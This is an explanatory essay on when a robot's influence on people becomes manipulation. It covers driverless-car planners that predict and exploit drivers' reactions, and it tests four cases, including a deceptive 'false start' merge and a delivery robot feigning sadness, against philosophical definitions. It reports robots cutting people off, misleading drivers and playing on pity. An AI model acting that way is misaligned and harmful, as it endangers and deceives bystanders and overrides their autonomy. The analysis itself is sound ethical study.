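# When a robot's influence on human behaviour is acceptable and when it is manipulation

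## What does it mean for a robot to influence the people around it?

A robot influences a person when its behaviour changes what that person does. Driverless cars, delivery robots and other machines that move among people do this all the time, often by accident and sometimes because their software relies on it. For example, a driverless car changing lanes on a busy motorway might move into a short gap, causing the driver behind to brake when she would otherwise have held her speed. Her braking lets the car change lanes sooner than if it had waited. We will call this case the small-gap merge.

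The driver is a bystander who doesn't own or operate the robot car and didn't hire it. People disagree about whether a robot may treat her this way and about how to decide. Possible grounds include how much the braking burdens her, whether a courteous human driver would have done the same, whether she could have expected it, whether she consented in any sense, and whether she could still have chosen otherwise.

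Three further cases raise the same question. In the false start, a driverless car begins a merge that it will not complete. The driver in the next lane sees it edging over and drops back to let it in. The software selected the movement to produce this reaction. In the slow-down, a driverless car brakes in front of a driver who wants to go faster. She loses patience and changes lane. In the plea, a pedestrian is in a delivery robot's way on the pavement. The robot shows a sad face on its screen and asks her to step aside. She feels sorry for it and moves.

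In all four cases, a person does something she would not have done without the robot, and this helps the robot with its task, but it is far from obvious that all four deserve the same verdict. One kind of planning software could produce all three driving cases, and much of the ethical argument depends on how that software treats the other driver.

### How planning software produces influence

A robot's planner is the part of its software that chooses its next movements. It scores each possible movement using a formula called a cost function, and a lower score is better. In *Courteous Autonomous Cars* (2018), Sun, Zhan and colleagues score a car's movements for safety, speed, comfort and distance from the goal. Other researchers reverse the sign of the cost function and call it a reward, which the planner maximises.

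On an empty road, a cost function of this kind is enough. In traffic, a movement's score also depends on what other drivers do, so the planner needs to predict their behaviour. In the older approach, the software first forecasts where the other cars will go, in the simplest versions by assuming that each keeps its present speed, and then looks for an efficient path that avoids their predicted positions. The forecast does not depend on what the robot does. The robot may well influence people, for example by blocking their way, but its planner cannot exploit this.

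Newer planners replace the fixed forecast with a human response model, a prediction of how a person will react to each movement that the robot might make. The usual construction begins by giving the human driver a cost function of her own. Sadigh (2020), in *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*, describes where it comes from: people drive in a simulator, and an algorithm works backwards from their driving to the weights that they seem to place on features such as the distance to the lane boundary or to other cars. (The technique goes by the name of inverse reinforcement learning.) The software then supposes that, whatever the robot does, she will reply with the movement that costs her least. Write $u_R$ for the robot's plan, $u_H$ for the driver's, and $C_R$ and $C_H$ for their two cost functions. Her best response to a given robot plan is

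$$u_H^*(u_R) = \arg\min_{u_H} C_H(u_R, u_H)$$

where "arg min" means the choice that makes the cost smallest. The robot's planner finally selects the plan that is cheapest for the robot once her reply has come in:

$$u_R^* = \arg\min_{u_R} C_R\big(u_R,\, u_H^*(u_R)\big)$$

The second formula contains the first. When the planner weighs up a movement, it is already counting on the reaction.

Game theorists call this arrangement a leader-follower game, or Stackelberg game. The leader moves first, knowing how the follower will reply, and the follower takes the leader's move as given. The robot is the leader even if its car is behind hers on the road. In real traffic, she may also be trying to influence the car while its planner computes how to influence her, and a planner that tried to follow this reasoning all the way would never finish. *Maximizing Road Capacity Using Cars that Influence People*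 (Lazar, Chandrasekher and colleagues, 2018) uses the leader-follower form to avoid this infinite regress. Sadigh's doctoral thesis, *Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (2017), gives two further reasons for using it. The full game is intractable when positions and speeds vary continuously, and people in everyday tasks tend not to settle into a Nash equilibrium (a pair of strategies from which neither side would gain by changing its strategy alone), so even a perfect solution would predict their behaviour badly.

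In this simplified model, the driver responds to the car but never tries to influence it. *Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (Fisac, Bronstein and colleagues, 2018) recovers some of the mutual dependence by adding a strategic game over a longer period, whose value guides the car's moment-to-moment planner. The method also allows for drivers who are not perfectly rational.

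The leader's commitment is also weaker than the word suggests. These planners compute a short sequence of movements, execute only the first, and compute again. In the simulations of Sun and colleagues, the sequence has ten steps of a tenth of a second each, so the car looks one second ahead and can revise its plan ten times in that second. A car that has begun to merge may therefore return to its lane at the next round of planning if she fails to brake.

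A toy example shows how much turns on the prediction. Let the car in the small-gap merge have two plans, to cut in or to wait, with these costs:

| Robot's plan | Driver's reply | Cost to the robot | Cost to the driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut in | Brakes | 5 | 4 |
| Cut in | Keeps her speed | 50 | 60 |
| Wait | Keeps her speed | 8 | 0 |

The figures of 50 and 60 represent a near-collision, and the 8 represents the delay of waiting. An older type of planner assumes that the driver will keep her speed whatever the robot does, so it compares 50 with 8 and waits. A planner with a response model first predicts her reaction. Once the car has cut in, her penalty is 4 for braking and 60 for holding her speed, so the planner predicts that she will brake. It then compares 5 with 8 and cuts in. The road, the cars and the robot's goals are the same in both calculations.

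No planner can be certain that she will brake. If she brakes with probability $p$, cutting in has an expected cost of $5p + 50(1-p)$, which is below 8 only when $p$ exceeds 42/45, or about 93 per cent. With these costs, the car should wait if there is any serious doubt that she is paying attention. Sadigh's 2020 article gives an example in which a car that otherwise changes lanes in front of a human driver holds back if it senses that the driver is distracted. This design is safer, but it also means that the drivers who are paying attention are the ones who have to brake.

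The planner uses the driver's own cost of 4 only to predict how she will respond. If braking cost her 40 instead, she would still brake, because the alternative costs her 60, and the car would still cut in to reduce its own cost by 3. A planner can therefore model accurately and in detail what a person cares about, yet give her interests no weight. Sun and colleagues propose fixing this with a courtesy term, which adds a penalty to the robot's cost function for leaving her worse off.

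Without that term, their simulated cars behave much as one would expect from the toy numbers. In one run, on a road at a tenth of real scale, both cars start at 0.85 metres per second; the robot car merges with a small gap and the human driver brakes to yield. In another, at a slightly higher speed, the robot car accelerates before cutting in. At an intersection, it immediately turns left across the path of a driver going straight, who again has to brake. The simulated driver is an ideal cost-minimiser whose cost function the planner knows, so the runs show what the method does when its prediction is right. They don't measure how often it would be right about people.

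### Why engineers wanted it

Engineers were trying to correct excessive caution in robots. A robot that must avoid everywhere a person might go can get stuck in a dense crowd, because the forecasts for all the pedestrians, taken together, may cover the ground ahead. The planner then finds no path that it can rate as safe, so the robot stops and stays stopped, although a person in the same spot would walk forward and others would make way. Roboticists call this the freezing-robot problem, and Trautman and Krause's 2010 paper on navigation in dense, interacting crowds is titled *Unfreezing the robot*. A car can get stuck in the same way at the end of a motorway slip road, waiting for a gap that nobody has a reason to open. Human drivers edge over until somebody yields, but a planner that treats everyone's speed as fixed cannot predict that this would work.

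The idea of planning with people's reactions entered driverless-car research largely through Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*. They observed that a car's movements change what other drivers do whether or not its software accounts for this, and proposed using that effect in planning. A poster on the work by Sadigh and colleagues shows the same pattern as the toy example, this time in a lane change. The car that treats the human driver as a moving obstacle merges behind her, while the car that anticipates her braking merges ahead.

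In simulation, the method produced some behaviour that nobody had explicitly programmed. The car merged in front of a human driver to slow her down or to reach its own goal faster. It blocked two lanes so that she moved to a third. At an intersection, it backed up slightly, and she went first. A human driver would probably read the reversing as politeness, but the software contained no signals and no model of communication. Reversing scored well because the response model predicted that she would then proceed. Influence need not disadvantage anyone, and a driver who gets to go first probably benefits from it.

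Sadigh and colleagues followed the simulations with a user study, whose results suggested that the car could change people's driving in the ways it had planned. The study matters more historically than as a measurement, because it supported the idea that a planner could aim for a human reaction and get it, and many later systems build on the same nested formula. A longer journal article by Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues (2018), *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, reported that a robot planning in this way was more efficient than one that treats the person as a moving obstacle.

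People do not always react to a robot as a simple model would predict. *Nudging human drivers via implicit communication by automated vehicles* describes a simulator experiment in which 19 drivers had to decide whether to turn left in front of an oncoming automated car. The car made small changes of speed as it approached, such as slowing briefly and then returning to its original speed. The brief decelerations affected what the drivers did, but the accelerations did not. The sample was small, but this asymmetry is a reason to be cautious about models of human response derived from first principles.

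By 2018 some of the same researchers had begun to worry about the opposite problem. Sun and colleagues, including Anca Dragan, who had also worked on the 2016 paper, remark that selfish cost functions did little harm as long as cars only predicted what people would do and kept out of their way, because this made the cars conservative. Once planners began to use people's reactions, they became better at minimizing the same selfish cost functions, and the cars started to cut people off and inch forward at intersections to go first.

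### Influence as by-product and influence as target

In the toy example, the robot's cost function doesn't include the driver's speed. The car's goal is to get into the lane, and cutting in scores well because she responds by braking. Engineers can also write the reaction they want into the cost function. Bansal, Cosgun and colleagues (2018), in *Collaborative Planning for Mixed-Autonomy Lane Merging*, point out that the 2016 work did this in places. To make the car slow a human driver down, its reward included the negative of her squared speed, so the car scored better the slower she went. They find it more natural to give a car only goals of its own, but add that the nested formula may then lead to selfish driving.

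The slow-down is targeted influence, and versions of it exist in simulation. In *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents*, Wang, Lyu and Dolan (2023) observe that many drivers stay in their lane out of habit, even when another lane would suit them better, until something blocks them. In their scenario, a driver follows a driverless car in the outer lane of a two-lane highway. Both travel at 20 metres per second, but she would prefer 25. The car first has to estimate her preferred speed. Her actual speed reveals little while she is behind the car, and a planner that only watched her estimated her preference at 19.86 metres per second. A planner that varied its own driving to see how she reacted reached an estimate of 23.56 within fifty seconds, above the threshold of 23 that Wang and colleagues set for the car to act. The car then heads for the widest gap in the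 inner-lane traffic and brakes in front of her, and she pulls out into the gap. A standard car-following formula simulated the human driver, so the study cannot show whether real drivers would take offence.

On this account the driver herself is among those who benefit, because she ends up in the faster lane. Lazar and colleagues also describe a car that slows down in front of a driver so that she changes lane, and they say openly that this works by anticipating her impatience, but their purpose is to sort the traffic so that the road holds more vehicles. Driverless cars can follow one another more closely than people can, so they nudge human drivers out from between them in order to travel together. Lazar and colleagues prove that the best arrangement can at most double the capacity of the worst assignment of cars to lanes. Everyone on the road shares this gain, and the driver who changes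 lane may or may not benefit noticeably. To keep the computation manageable, each car predicts its influence on a single human driver and treats everybody else's actions as fixed, so its plan ignores its effect on anyone who has to brake behind her.

The same braking manoeuvre can thus serve the robot's passenger, the traffic as a whole or the person at whom the car directs it. It can also serve to gather information. Wang and colleagues have their car alternate between five seconds of passive observation and five seconds of probing, in which it chooses movements for the information that the person's reaction will yield. Sadigh and colleagues describe a car that inches forward at an intersection to see whether it can go through. Such probes resemble the false start, because in both cases the car begins a movement to get a reaction. But a probing car may well complete the movement if the reaction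 is favourable, whereas the car in the false start never will.

### A definition and what it leaves out

For years researchers built influential robots without agreeing on what made a robot influential. Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, offer a formal definition. It uses the notion of a policy, which is a rule that says what an agent will do given everything that has happened so far. The robot begins with some initial policy and the human with a baseline policy. A new robot policy is influential if it meets two conditions:

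1. The robot's expected total reward is higher under the new policy than under the initial one.
2. The human, when she interacts with the new policy, follows a policy different from her baseline.

The definition applies only when the robot's performance depends on what the human does and the human is willing to change what she does in response to the robot. A car that overtakes someone who neither notices nor adjusts has not influenced her.

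In the toy example, let waiting be the initial policy and cutting in the new one. The robot's cost falls from 8 to 5, and the driver brakes where she would have held her speed, so the merge seems to qualify. But if her rule all along was to brake whenever somebody cuts in, the merge changes her action without changing her rule, which makes it less clear that the second condition is met. Sagheb and colleagues apply this condition loosely in their own examples, counting a car that nudges into a lane and makes a driver yield as a plain case of influence.

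The larger gap is that neither condition depends on whether the person gains or loses. The merge counts as influential if the driver's cost of braking rises from 4 to 40, and it still counts if she gains from the change, as the driver in the slow-down may. Sagheb and colleagues are aware of the dangers, and warn that cars which repeatedly merge in front of people may make those people more aggressive, an effect that bears on their studies of repeated encounters. But they want a quantity that a planner can optimise, and the robot's reward is the natural choice. Calling a robot influential in their sense therefore tells us that it succeeded, but not whether it behaved well.

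The first condition also makes their definition of influence narrower than the ordinary one. If a delivery robot startles a cyclist into swerving and gains nothing by it, the robot has not influenced him by their definition, but in the ordinary, broader sense it has, because it changed what he did. Some researchers measure influence in something like the broader sense, by checking whether a person would behave differently if the robot were not there. Sagheb and colleagues set such measures aside because, they argue, not every departure from someone's normal behaviour is meaningful. That is reasonable for a designer who wants to improve a planner, but the broader sense is the one that matters for the cyclist.

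They also distinguish influence by action from influence by design. In influence by action, the robot selects movements that guide people towards states that suit it. In influence by design, features such as the robot's appearance, posture, apparent gender or transparency about its workings alter how willing people are to cooperate with it. The small-gap merge, the false start and the slow-down are all influence by action. The plea combines the two, because a designer gave the robot a face that can look sad and the robot shows that expression when a pedestrian stands in the way. The engineering literature on planners is much more useful for the first three cases than for the plea, since a response model built from lane positions and speeds cannot represent pity.

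Moral judgements about influence usually rely on a different set of terms. Persuasion changes what someone does by offering her reasons she can weigh for herself. Coercion gets someone to act by making the alternative so bad that nobody could reasonably expect her to choose it. Most philosophers take manipulation to be a form of influence that is neither rational persuasion nor coercion, though they disagree about its exact definition. Roboticists also use the word "manipulate", but not to draw this contrast. When Lazar and colleagues write that a car's optimisation can implicitly "manipulate" a driver's actions, they mean that the optimisation changes those actions.

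## What is manipulation, and which robot actions fit the definitions?

All four of our example cases are manipulation in the broad sense that Lazar and colleagues use. Some psychologists, such as David Buss and his colleagues, use the word just as broadly, more or less as a synonym for influence. In everyday speech, it has a narrower meaning and usually implies blame.

Whether a robot manipulates someone in this narrower sense is a separate question from whether it thereby does wrong. *The Ethics of Manipulation*, Robert Noggle's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2018, revised 2026), distinguishes the identification question (which influences are manipulative?) from the evaluation question (when is manipulation wrong, and why?). An answer to one limits the answers available to the other. Someone who defined manipulation as every influence other than rational persuasion and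 coercion, and held that manipulation is always wrong, would have to condemn people who dress up for job interviews, since good clothes on one day are poor evidence of what somebody is like. She would also have to condemn much ordinary driving, because drivers influence one another constantly and hardly ever by argument.

Most definitions also refer to the manipulator's intentions. Whether a planner can intend anything is a separate dispute, so the verdicts below are based on the assumption that a person chose each of the four movements knowing how the driver or pedestrian would react.

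### Competing definitions

One popular idea is that manipulation is covert. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines online manipulation as the use of information technology to influence someone's decisions covertly, by exploiting weaknesses in how she makes them. An influence is covert if she isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it. Framing effects fit this well. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation if the surgeon tells them that 90 per cent survive it than if he tells them that 10 per cent die, and a patient may never notice that the wording swayed her. But people also call some open influence manipulative, such as a teenager's nagging for a new phone, guilt trips and peer pressure.

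Perhaps only the intention has to be hidden. Radim Belohrad argues that manipulators always project intentions that differ from their real ones. This fits Iago, who poses as Othello's friend while planning to destroy him, but not the teenager, whose parents know what the nagging is for.

Philosophers who regard manipulation as trickery also favour Iago as an example. In *Manipulative Actions* (1996), Noggle argued that a belief should be true, an emotion should suit the situation, and attention should go to whatever matters for the choice. He defined manipulating someone as trying to make her fall short of these standards. Deception is then a special case, in which the manipulator tries to give her a false belief. Iago deceives Othello, but he also stirs up suspicions that the facts don't warrant. Anne Barnhill (2014) adds that the manipulated person typically falls short in ways that are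 against her own interest.

Pressure is the main difficulty for this view. Klenk, in *Interpersonal Manipulation*, describes a husband who cooks badly and tells his wife that he will hurt himself unless she eats her lunch. If he means it, she believes nothing false and her alarm is appropriate, yet emotional blackmail is a standard example of manipulation. Klenk also describes a school cafeteria manager who places healthy food where pupils are most likely to take it. The manager wants them to eat better but doesn't care whether they choose it for good reasons. Klenk thinks this is manipulation too. It probably isn't on Barnhill's definition, because the pupils benefit.

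Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King explain manipulation in terms of pressure instead. In *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986), they place it between rational persuasion, which exerts no pressure, and coercion, which exerts the most. They imagine a doctor who makes it clear that he or she will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced the drug is the best course but takes it to stay on good terms with the doctor. A definition based only on pressure would exclude Iago, who misleads Othello without pressuring him, so most philosophers who write about manipulative pressure claim only that it is one form of manipulation.

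Joel Rudinow thought even this claim went too far. In a 1978 paper, he argued that pressure is manipulative only if the manipulator aims it at a supposed weakness that will leave the person unable to resist. He defined manipulation as influence by deception or by playing on a supposed weakness. This definition covers both Iago and the nagging teenager, but it doesn't explain why we use one word for both.

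One explanation is that trickery and pressure both interfere with how a person responds to her reasons. Moti Gorin (2018) writes that manipulation is a process of influence that deliberately fails to track reasons. According to Massimo Renzo (2025), the manipulator intentionally interferes with someone's efforts to respond adequately to her reasons, so that she fails to do what she has reason to do, or does it for the wrong reason. Neither thinks the manipulator has to disable the person's capacity to reason. Gorin's example, in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* (2014), is a presidential candidate who doubts that God exists but quotes Scripture to win religious voters. His plan depends on their ability to reason, because they have to infer that he is like them and that this is a reason to vote for him.

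Another of Gorin's examples is a problem for the whole approach. Jacques believes that without God, life would be meaningless and he would have no reason to go on living. His cousin James, who will inherit his money, gives him the best arguments for atheism. Jacques reflects on them carefully, accepts them and kills himself. James seems to be a manipulator, but Jacques's reasoning contained no error, given what he already believed. We could say that Jacques responded badly to his reasons only if we meant reasons that he should have recognised but didn't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects more generally that there are many kinds of reasons, such as moral, prudential, subjective and objective ones, and that the definition is hard to assess until its defenders say which kind they mean.

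Noggle has since proposed a different common factor. His 2025 book *Manipulation* defines manipulation as influence that works by inducing a mistake. The mistake is a faulty state of mind in cases of trickery, and akrasia, or acting against one's own better judgement, in cases of pressure. For example, a parent who buys the phone to stop the nagging may still believe that buying it is a bad idea. Shlomo Cohen has questioned whether manipulative pressure works this way, and Klenk's lunch example somewhat supports his doubt. The wife may sensibly judge that eating a bad lunch is better than letting her husband hurt himself, in which case he has manipulated her without her making a mistake.

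Cohen himself argues, in *The Concept and Ethics of Manipulation* (2025), that no set of necessary and sufficient conditions will ever fit. He treats manipulation as a cluster concept, which applies to a case according to how closely it resembles the clearest examples. What makes those examples clear, he thinks, is that they invite a comparison with operating a machine. The comparison is more apt the more of the following features an influence has, and the more strongly it has them:

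- the influencer intends to influence the person in this machine-like way;
- the influence works by getting into her head;
- it exploits her psychological vulnerabilities;
- it isn't transparent;
- it has effects that she doesn't want;
- it differs from what one would expect in the situation.

So there is no sharp border between manipulation and other influence. In *Online manipulation*, Jongepier and Klenk (2022) are not troubled by vague borders. Adapting a comparison from the philosopher Sophie Grace Chappell, they point out that geologists study mountains even though nobody can say exactly what makes something a mountain. A more serious worry is that Cohen's concept is too broad. He counts it as manipulation to calm someone's insecurities by non-rational means so that a conversation goes more smoothly, but few people would call that manipulation.

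### The four cases under each definition

The table gives the verdict that each definition seems to imply about each case.

| Definition: manipulation is ... | Small-gap merge | False start | Slow-down | Plea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hidden influence | No | Yes | Disputed | No |
| trickery | No | Yes | Probably not | Probably |
| non-coercive pressure | Disputed | Disputed | Yes | Yes, but mild |
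| interference with responding to reasons | No | Yes | Disputed | Probably |
| inducing a mistake | No | Yes | Only if she acts against her own judgement | Probably |
| a cluster of features | Weak resemblance | Strong resemblance | Moderate resemblance | Moderate resemblance |

In the false start, the driver drops back because she falsely believes that the car is moving into her lane. She can see the car edging over, but the fact that it will never complete the merge is hidden from her. When it straightens up again, she will probably suppose that something prevented it from merging.

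The merge leaves her with no false beliefs, because the car really is in front of her. Her alarm suits the situation, and braking is the correct response to the reasons she now has. The merge could be manipulation only under the pressure definition, because the car has attached a penalty, a near-collision in the toy example, to keeping her speed.

The threat of a collision may be too much pressure to count as manipulation. Michael Kligman and Charles Culver separate manipulative pressure from coercion by asking whether we could reasonably expect a rational person to resist it, and nobody expects a driver to accept a collision. A very tight merge therefore looks more like coercion, while a merge that would leave the two cars uncomfortably close for a few seconds counts as manipulation. It would be strange if the car could start manipulating the driver by giving her more room. Rudinow's restriction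 avoids this result, because the car relies on her ability to brake and not on any weakness. The false start may also involve too much pressure to count as manipulation, since the driver is again responding to the prospect of a collision, although the collision was never going to happen.

The definitions disagree most about the slow-down. The driver knows that the car ahead has braked and that this annoys her, but not that it braked to make her leave. The influence is therefore hidden only if we include its purpose, as Belohrad would. The car doesn't obviously trick her, since it really is slow and impatience is an ordinary reaction to slow cars. But she probably assumes that it will stay slow, when it may speed up as soon as she has gone.

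The remaining verdicts on the slow-down depend on the driver. Suppose a driver has stayed in her lane only out of habit. If the braking affects her reasoning at all, it corrects a mistake, and by Barnhill's standard the car doesn't manipulate her, because she gains. Another driver has decided to stay in her lane because her exit is close, but she pulls out because she can't bear to sit behind the car any longer. She has acted against her own judgement, so on Noggle's 2025 definition the car has manipulated her, and Renzo would probably agree. The pressure definition doesn't require these details. Braking makes it unpleasant for her to stay, but she could reasonably put up with it.

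In the plea, the robot's request is open and the pedestrian knows why she steps aside. The important question is whether her pity is appropriate. Some appeals to emotion are fine. Graphic pictures of what smoking does to the body don't seem manipulative, even when viewers learn nothing new from them, presumably because fear is a fitting response to lung disease. Pity is a fitting response to a creature that can suffer. If a delivery robot feels nothing when somebody blocks its way, her pity is misplaced, which makes the plea manipulative on Noggle's 1996 definition. She may have had a good reason to move anyway, since the pavement is narrow and someone is waiting for a parcel. If so, she did what she had reason to do, but for the wrong reason, which Renzo's definition explicitly counts as manipulation. On the pressure definition, the sad face makes refusing slightly unpleasant emotionally,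 much as a guilt trip does, though more mildly.

The four cases have Cohen's features to different degrees. The false start has nearly all of them. The slow-down exploits impatience for a purpose the driver cannot see, while the plea works on pity openly. The merge has an effect the driver doesn't want, but merging is routine on motorways and the car conceals nothing. Cohen's comparison of manipulation to operating a machine raises a problem, because any planner with a response model chooses its movements for the reactions they will produce, which is close to literally operating someone. This is as true of the car that backs up at an intersection and lets a human driver go first as it is of the false start, so the planning method alone doesn't show that a car is manipulating anyone.

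Trickery, bad responses to reasons and induced mistakes are closely related ideas, so when all three definitions give the same verdict, they are not three independent pieces of evidence. Counting the entries in each column is therefore a poor way to settle the matter. The verdict on the false start is the most secure because trickery and concealment both support it. The plea is less certain because several of its verdicts depend on one assumption, that the pedestrian pities the robot for feelings it doesn't have.

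### Changing the situation or changing the person

The definitions mostly describe what a manipulator does to someone's thinking, but people also talk of manipulating a situation. Rudinow's best-known example involves both kinds of manipulation. A man named Smith asks a psychiatric clinic to admit him, and the admitting officer refuses. Smith then says he will climb the water tower and make such a scene that she will have to take him. Half an hour later he returns with policemen, who say they talked him down and suggest that the clinic keep him overnight, and the clinic admits him.

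Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, uses the story to distinguish psychological from situational manipulation. Smith manipulates the policemen psychologically by giving them the false belief that he might kill himself. He manipulates the admitting officer situationally, leaving her no viable alternative to doing what he wants without deceiving her. Noggle separates this from another kind of situational manipulation, which doesn't require anyone to change a decision. When a party redraws electoral districts in its own favour, people can vote exactly as before and the party still wins. In the merge, the car changes the driver's situation so that braking becomes the rational thing to do, much as Smith changes the admitting officer's situation. In the false start, the car gives the driver a false belief, as Smith does with the policemen.

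For this reason, some philosophers would not call the merge manipulation. Joseph Raz claims that manipulation perverts how a person reaches decisions or forms preferences but, unlike coercion, leaves her options alone. Claudia Mills likewise reserves the word for some of the changes that people make to the internal, subjective side of a choice. By Raz's test, the false start is manipulative because the driver's lane stays open and only her decision-making goes wrong. The plea also leaves the pedestrian's options alone. The merge is not manipulation by this test, because it removes the option of driving on safely.

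The slow-down changes her options by making her lane slower, but it may also make her so impatient that she decides badly. It is unclear from Raz's contrast what to call an influence that does both.

The line is harder to draw for moving machines, because a car's body is both an obstacle and a signal. When a car first drifts towards the lane marking, the next lane is still clear, so the drift affects a driver there only through what it leads her to expect. Her options change only once the car fills the gap. She will often brake before then, while an honest merge and a false start may still look exactly alike, and in both cases she has reacted to a signal.

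The car may also replan, abandoning its merge if the other driver doesn't brake. Its movement then signals a merge that will happen only if she acts on the signal. This doesn't make every such merge a false start, because the car will merge if she yields, whereas in a false start it won't merge whatever she does. But she can't see this difference from the road, because it lies in the software's policy.

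We can't rescue the distinction by asking whether the manipulator changed something in the world or in the person's head. When Iago drops a handkerchief where it will mislead Othello, he moves a physical object, but it affects Othello only by making him suspicious. Someone who threatens to end a friendship changes the other person's options, but this seems to interfere with her mind at least as directly as the handkerchief interferes with Othello's.

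Alan Strudler's formula gives us a more useful test. He describes manipulation as changing someone's behaviour through a chain of events that works only because she is unaware of it. We can ask what the driver would do if she knew everything about the car's plan. She would still brake in the merge, but she would keep her speed in the false start. In the slow-down, it depends on whether she would wait for the car to speed up again. Full knowledge would change the pedestrian's behaviour only if she had mistaken the sad face for real distress. The test gives sensible answers without our having to decide when the car stops being a signal and becomes an obstacle. It doesn't detect nagging, which works on people who know what is going on, but Strudler described his formula only as sufficient for manipulation.

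A car cannot avoid influencing the drivers around it, but that doesn't make it acceptable to choose the car's movements for the sake of any effect whatsoever. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jones is on his way to a job interview on a subway train so crowded that passengers can't help bumping into each other. He deliberately bumps a rival candidate out of the door just as it closes. Jones is to blame for that bump, which was avoidable even though some bumping was not.

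### Why manipulation is wrong, when it is

Few philosophers think that manipulation is always wrong on balance. If an interrogator can trick a captured terrorist into revealing where a bomb is, most people think that he should. One view is that manipulation is wrong pro tanto, meaning that it always counts against an act but other considerations can outweigh it. Another is that there is only a presumption against manipulation, which some circumstances cancel completely. Marcia Baron (2014) defends a combination of the two. When an athlete misleads an opponent with a feint, the presumption is cancelled and there is nothing to regret. In most of life the presumption holds, and only a strong enough reason can justify manipulating someone.

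Cohen denies that manipulation is even typically bad, since it smooths over awkwardness and misunderstanding. He holds this view partly because he defines manipulation so broadly. If calming someone's insecurities is manipulation, then plenty of manipulation is harmless, but we learn little from this about the false start.

Harm is the most obvious explanation of why manipulation is wrong when it is wrong, but it does not seem to cover every case. Iago ruins Othello, and a manipulative partner may come to dominate a relationship. Yet manipulation sometimes benefits its target, and many people still object to it. Harm also cannot explain the difference between the two merging manoeuvres. The false start would still seem worse even if dropping back for it were exactly as bad for the driver as braking for the merge.

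Autonomy offers a better explanation of this difference. In the merge she makes her own decision about a real situation, whereas in the false start the car has already chosen the false belief on which she will base her decision. But it isn't clear that manipulation always reduces autonomy. For example, a woman who has left an abusive partner may be tempted to return, and a friend may manipulate her into staying away. He has helped her carry out her own decision, though it would have been better to find an honest way to do so. Sarah Buss goes further, arguing that manipulation does not undermine autonomy because it leaves the person's ability to choose intact.

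*Evaluating Manipulation* (2025) adds an argument from welfare that doesn't depend on the value of autonomy. When people manipulate someone for her own good, they replace her choice with theirs, although she probably knows more about her own life than they do. This applies well to the slow-down, because a planner may estimate a driver's preferred speed quite closely without detecting that she wants the next exit.

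Other philosophers think manipulation is wrong because of how the manipulator treats the person. Mills writes that manipulators see reasons as "causal levers" and will use a bad reason as readily as a good one if it produces the behaviour they want. A planner that selects its movements by their predicted effect on the driver seems to treat her reasons this way. But so does anyone who edges out of a side road counting on other drivers to brake, and it would be absurd to condemn everyone who does this.

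Renzo's version distinguishes more finely between cases. He thinks the manipulator takes over a person's capacity to act for reasons and turns it against itself. In the merge, the driver's judgement serves both the car's purpose and her own, since it keeps her out of a collision. In the false start, her judgement leads her to give up space she had no reason to give up. Renzo applies the same idea to well-meant manipulation. Someone who manipulates me to help me reach my own goal has still not treated me as free to decide whether and how to pursue it. On this view, if the slow-down was manipulation, a driver could have a complaint about it even if she ends up in a faster lane.

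Sophie Gibert (2023) rejects all these explanations. She argues that manipulation is wrong only when, and because, it infringes some other right against interference. Parmer (2024) describes several of Gibert's examples in *Manipulation in Work and Play*. In one, a basketball player taunts an opponent for playing it safe, and the opponent starts taking risky shots. In another, a saleswoman shows a customer the suits before the sweaters, so that the high prices of the suits make him willing to pay more for a sweater. The opponent and the customer both reason worse as a result, but Gibert's intuition is that neither is wronged, so worse reasoning cannot be what makes manipulation wrong.

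Parmer replies, in an unpublished manuscript, that manipulation is wrong by default, meaning that it needs a special justification. Many of Gibert's examples are morally controversial. Where the tactics are acceptable, the conventions of the competition may explain why. Parmer also challenges her account of a case in which Molly tells Tom, truthfully, that Sue has only ever dated tall men. Tom isn't tall, and Molly hopes he will wrongly conclude that Sue has no interest in him. Gibert says this is wrong because Tom has a right not to be misled. Parmer objects that this is ad hoc, because Gibert has no general theory of which rights against interference people have, and it would be odd to have a right against being misled but none against being manipulated.

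The dispute makes little difference to the false start. Gibert can say that the car infringes the driver's right not to be misled. Parmer can say that the car needs a special justification and that the conventions of sport don't supply one, since a driver on a motorway hasn't agreed to a contest that allows feints. They would disagree about the plea, because it is hard to name a right that the robot infringes when it looks sad at a pedestrian. If there is none, then on Gibert's view the robot doesn't wrong her even if it manipulates her, while Parmer would still ask what justifies it. Parmer's view seems closer to how people complain, since "that was manipulative" sounds like an objection in itself. But on Gibert's view a critic of the robot must say exactly what the pedestrian had a claim to, which helps designers who need to know what to change.

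Whichever of these explanations is right, the verdicts in the table do not settle what a robot may do. A car that cuts in so tightly that the driver behind has to brake dangerously hard wrongs her by putting her at risk, even if it didn't hide anything or mislead anyone, and whether or not we call this manipulation. Now suppose a car detects a child about to step into the next lane, and a van hides him from the driver in that lane. The car begins a merge that it won't complete, she drops back, and the child crosses safely. On most of the definitions this is manipulation, though Barnhill might exempt it because the driver didn't want to hit anyone. But it is hardly wrong on balance. If sounding the horn would have slowed her just as surely, the car should have done that instead.

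## Can a robot manipulate someone when nobody intends it?

The verdicts in the table rest on the assumption that a person chose each movement knowing how the driver or pedestrian would react. But a real planner usually finds its movements by searching for those that score best on its objective, which is how the car in the 2016 simulations came to reverse at the intersection. A planner might find the false start in the same way, if edging towards the next lane made a driver drop back and the extra room improved the car's score. She would then be acting on a false belief that nobody intended to give her.

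Most definitions of manipulation, as written, don't cover influence that nobody intends. Noggle's 1996 definition requires an attempt to make someone fall short of a standard, and Renzo's requires intentional interference. A planner has a cost function but no obvious intentions. Taken literally, these definitions count the false start as manipulation if an engineer thought of it but not if an optimiser found it, even though the driver sees and does the same things either way.

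### Manipulation without a manipulator

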